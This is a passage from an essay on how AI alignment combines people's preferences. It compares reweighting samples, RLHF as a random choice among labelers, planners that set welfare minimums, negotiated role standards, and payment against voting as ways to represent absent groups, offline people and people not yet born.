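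Reweighting becomes less reliable as a group gets scarcer in the sample. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains two people who are normally offline, though such people make up 24% of the world. To restore that share, each of the two has to count about 158 times as much as any other participant. If one of them dislikes long answers, the model will be trained as if about 12% of humanity shared that dislike.

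Reweighting can't help a group that has nobody in the sample, just as doubling all low incomes left the destitute people's bids at zero. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary RLHF affects people's welfare as if the model answered each question by picking a labeler at random and doing what that person would choose. Changing the weights changes how often each labeler is picked, but it can't cause someone who isn't a labeler to be picked.

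Quotas do have one advantage over prices here, because an unfilled quota shows that a group is missing, while a sales report doesn't show who couldn't buy. If Sana and colleagues had required at least one offline person and their pool had none, the algorithm would have found no valid panel, which would have alerted them to the gap. This works only if the designer thinks to write the quota.

An AI model might fill in for the missing people by predicting what they would say. The Collective Intelligence Project has built tests of these "digital twins" that compare a model's predictions with real people's answers from the Global Dialogues. Agnew, the project's research director, describes the tests as a way to check whether such predictions represent real communities accurately. No such answers exist for people who are offline, so a prediction based on their online neighbors could be badly wrong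 without anyone noticing. Researchers could fix this by interviewing some offline people, but they can't interview people who will be born in 2100.

### A planner who sets a minimum

Wojtowicz and colleagues also work out how a planner could protect people whom an ordinary total would sacrifice. They describe each person's preferences with a list of numbers, one for each feature of an answer that might matter to them. A second list summarizes how the model behaves across all the choices it faces. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives the person's welfare. The planner then looks for the behavior that maximizes

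w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …, with every U at or above its minimum,

where U is a person's welfare and w is their welfare weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution is the same as if the planner had dropped the minimums and added something extra to the weights of the people who would otherwise fall below them. Everyone else's weight stays as it was.

As a simplified example, suppose a planner has 10 units of training effort to divide. Each unit gives email users a benefit of 1 if it goes to business emails, or destitute people a benefit of 5 if it goes to emergency aid. If payment sets the weights, destitute people have a weight of zero because they have no money, and emails get all 10 units. If the planner must also give destitute people a benefit of at least 15, aid gets three units and emails get seven. The planner might have chosen the same split if destitute people had a weight of 0.2,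 because a unit would then be worth the same in either use (0.2 × 5 = 1).

The minimum helps them because it adds to their weight instead of multiplying it. But the planner chose the 15, the list of people who get a minimum, and the starting weights. If the planner sets high minimums for everybody, it may be impossible to meet them all.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbots' answers. Without minimums, both RLHF and simply maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than if the model had chosen between answers at random. Minimums removed these harms but lowered average welfare somewhat, because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to accommodate.

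Random choice is a modest standard, though. A Hausa speaker whom the model neither helps nor harms has a welfare of zero, which meets a minimum of zero. To prevent neglect, the planner has to set the minimum higher, which requires guessing the preferences of any group that nobody has surveyed. Research on child development would make some guesses about toddlers much better than others, while for people in 2100 the planner would have to guess as any trustee does.

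### Agreeing on standards instead of adding up preferences

Perhaps the mistake is to add up people's preferences at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't aim to satisfy anyone's total preferences, because preferences change, people build them out of deeper values, and some values can't be traded against one another on a single scale. The paper proposes that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on.

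People already judge nurses and teachers this way. A nurse gives a baby the right dose without weighing the baby's wishes against those of the patients who pay the hospital most. Similarly, a standard could forbid talking toys to discourage a child from playing with other children. It would protect a two-year-old without anyone working out what she would pay or how she would vote.

This approach also handles disagreement more honestly than a total does. In Montréal, Mushkani asked residents to compare images of public spaces from two AI models, one of which had learned from local people's choices. Of their 2,100 judgments, 700 favored that model, 300 favored the other, and 1,100 were neutral. Mushkani treats so much neutrality as a reason for further discussion rather than forcing a score.

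Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate an agreement, but somebody has to decide who is relevant. A baby can't negotiate, so adults have to ask on her behalf what she could reasonably object to. Standards can rule out a cruel toy, but they are little help in dividing scarce resources. Someone still has to compare amounts to decide how many servers should answer questions in Hausa and how many should write software for banks.

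### Is payment any worse than voting?

All these methods depend on a judgment that has to come from outside the method. Huang and colleagues say that designers have to define the relevant public first. But this shared dependence doesn't justify using payment as a foundation, because much of payment's appeal was that nobody at an AI company would have to decide what is good for everyone else. A defender who replies that voting needs outside judgment too has accepted the fourth premise and given up that advantage.

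Voting is still easier to repair. If the designers of a vote have left out street traders, they can change one rule, and each trader then counts as much as a banker. Admitting the traders to a market gives them only as much weight as their money, and somebody has to pay to give them more. Equal budgets reduce this difference, since "the same amount for everyone" is as simple a rule as "one person, one vote", but a government would have to fund the budgets every year.

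Payment measures how much people care better than a plain headcount does. Under the headcount, the business emails ranked above emergency aid because strength of preference wasn't counted. That advantage is a good reason to use prices among people whose budgets are already fair, but not to let prices decide who has a budget.

Voting loses most of its advantage over spending when the people to be counted are not yet born. A representative could vote for them, just as a trustee could spend money for them, but no one knows how many there will be. If each of the roughly 9 billion people likely to be born by 2100 had one vote, their representative could outvote everyone now alive. Few people would accept that, so the living would have to choose a smaller share for them, using the same kind of judgment that sets a trustee's budget.
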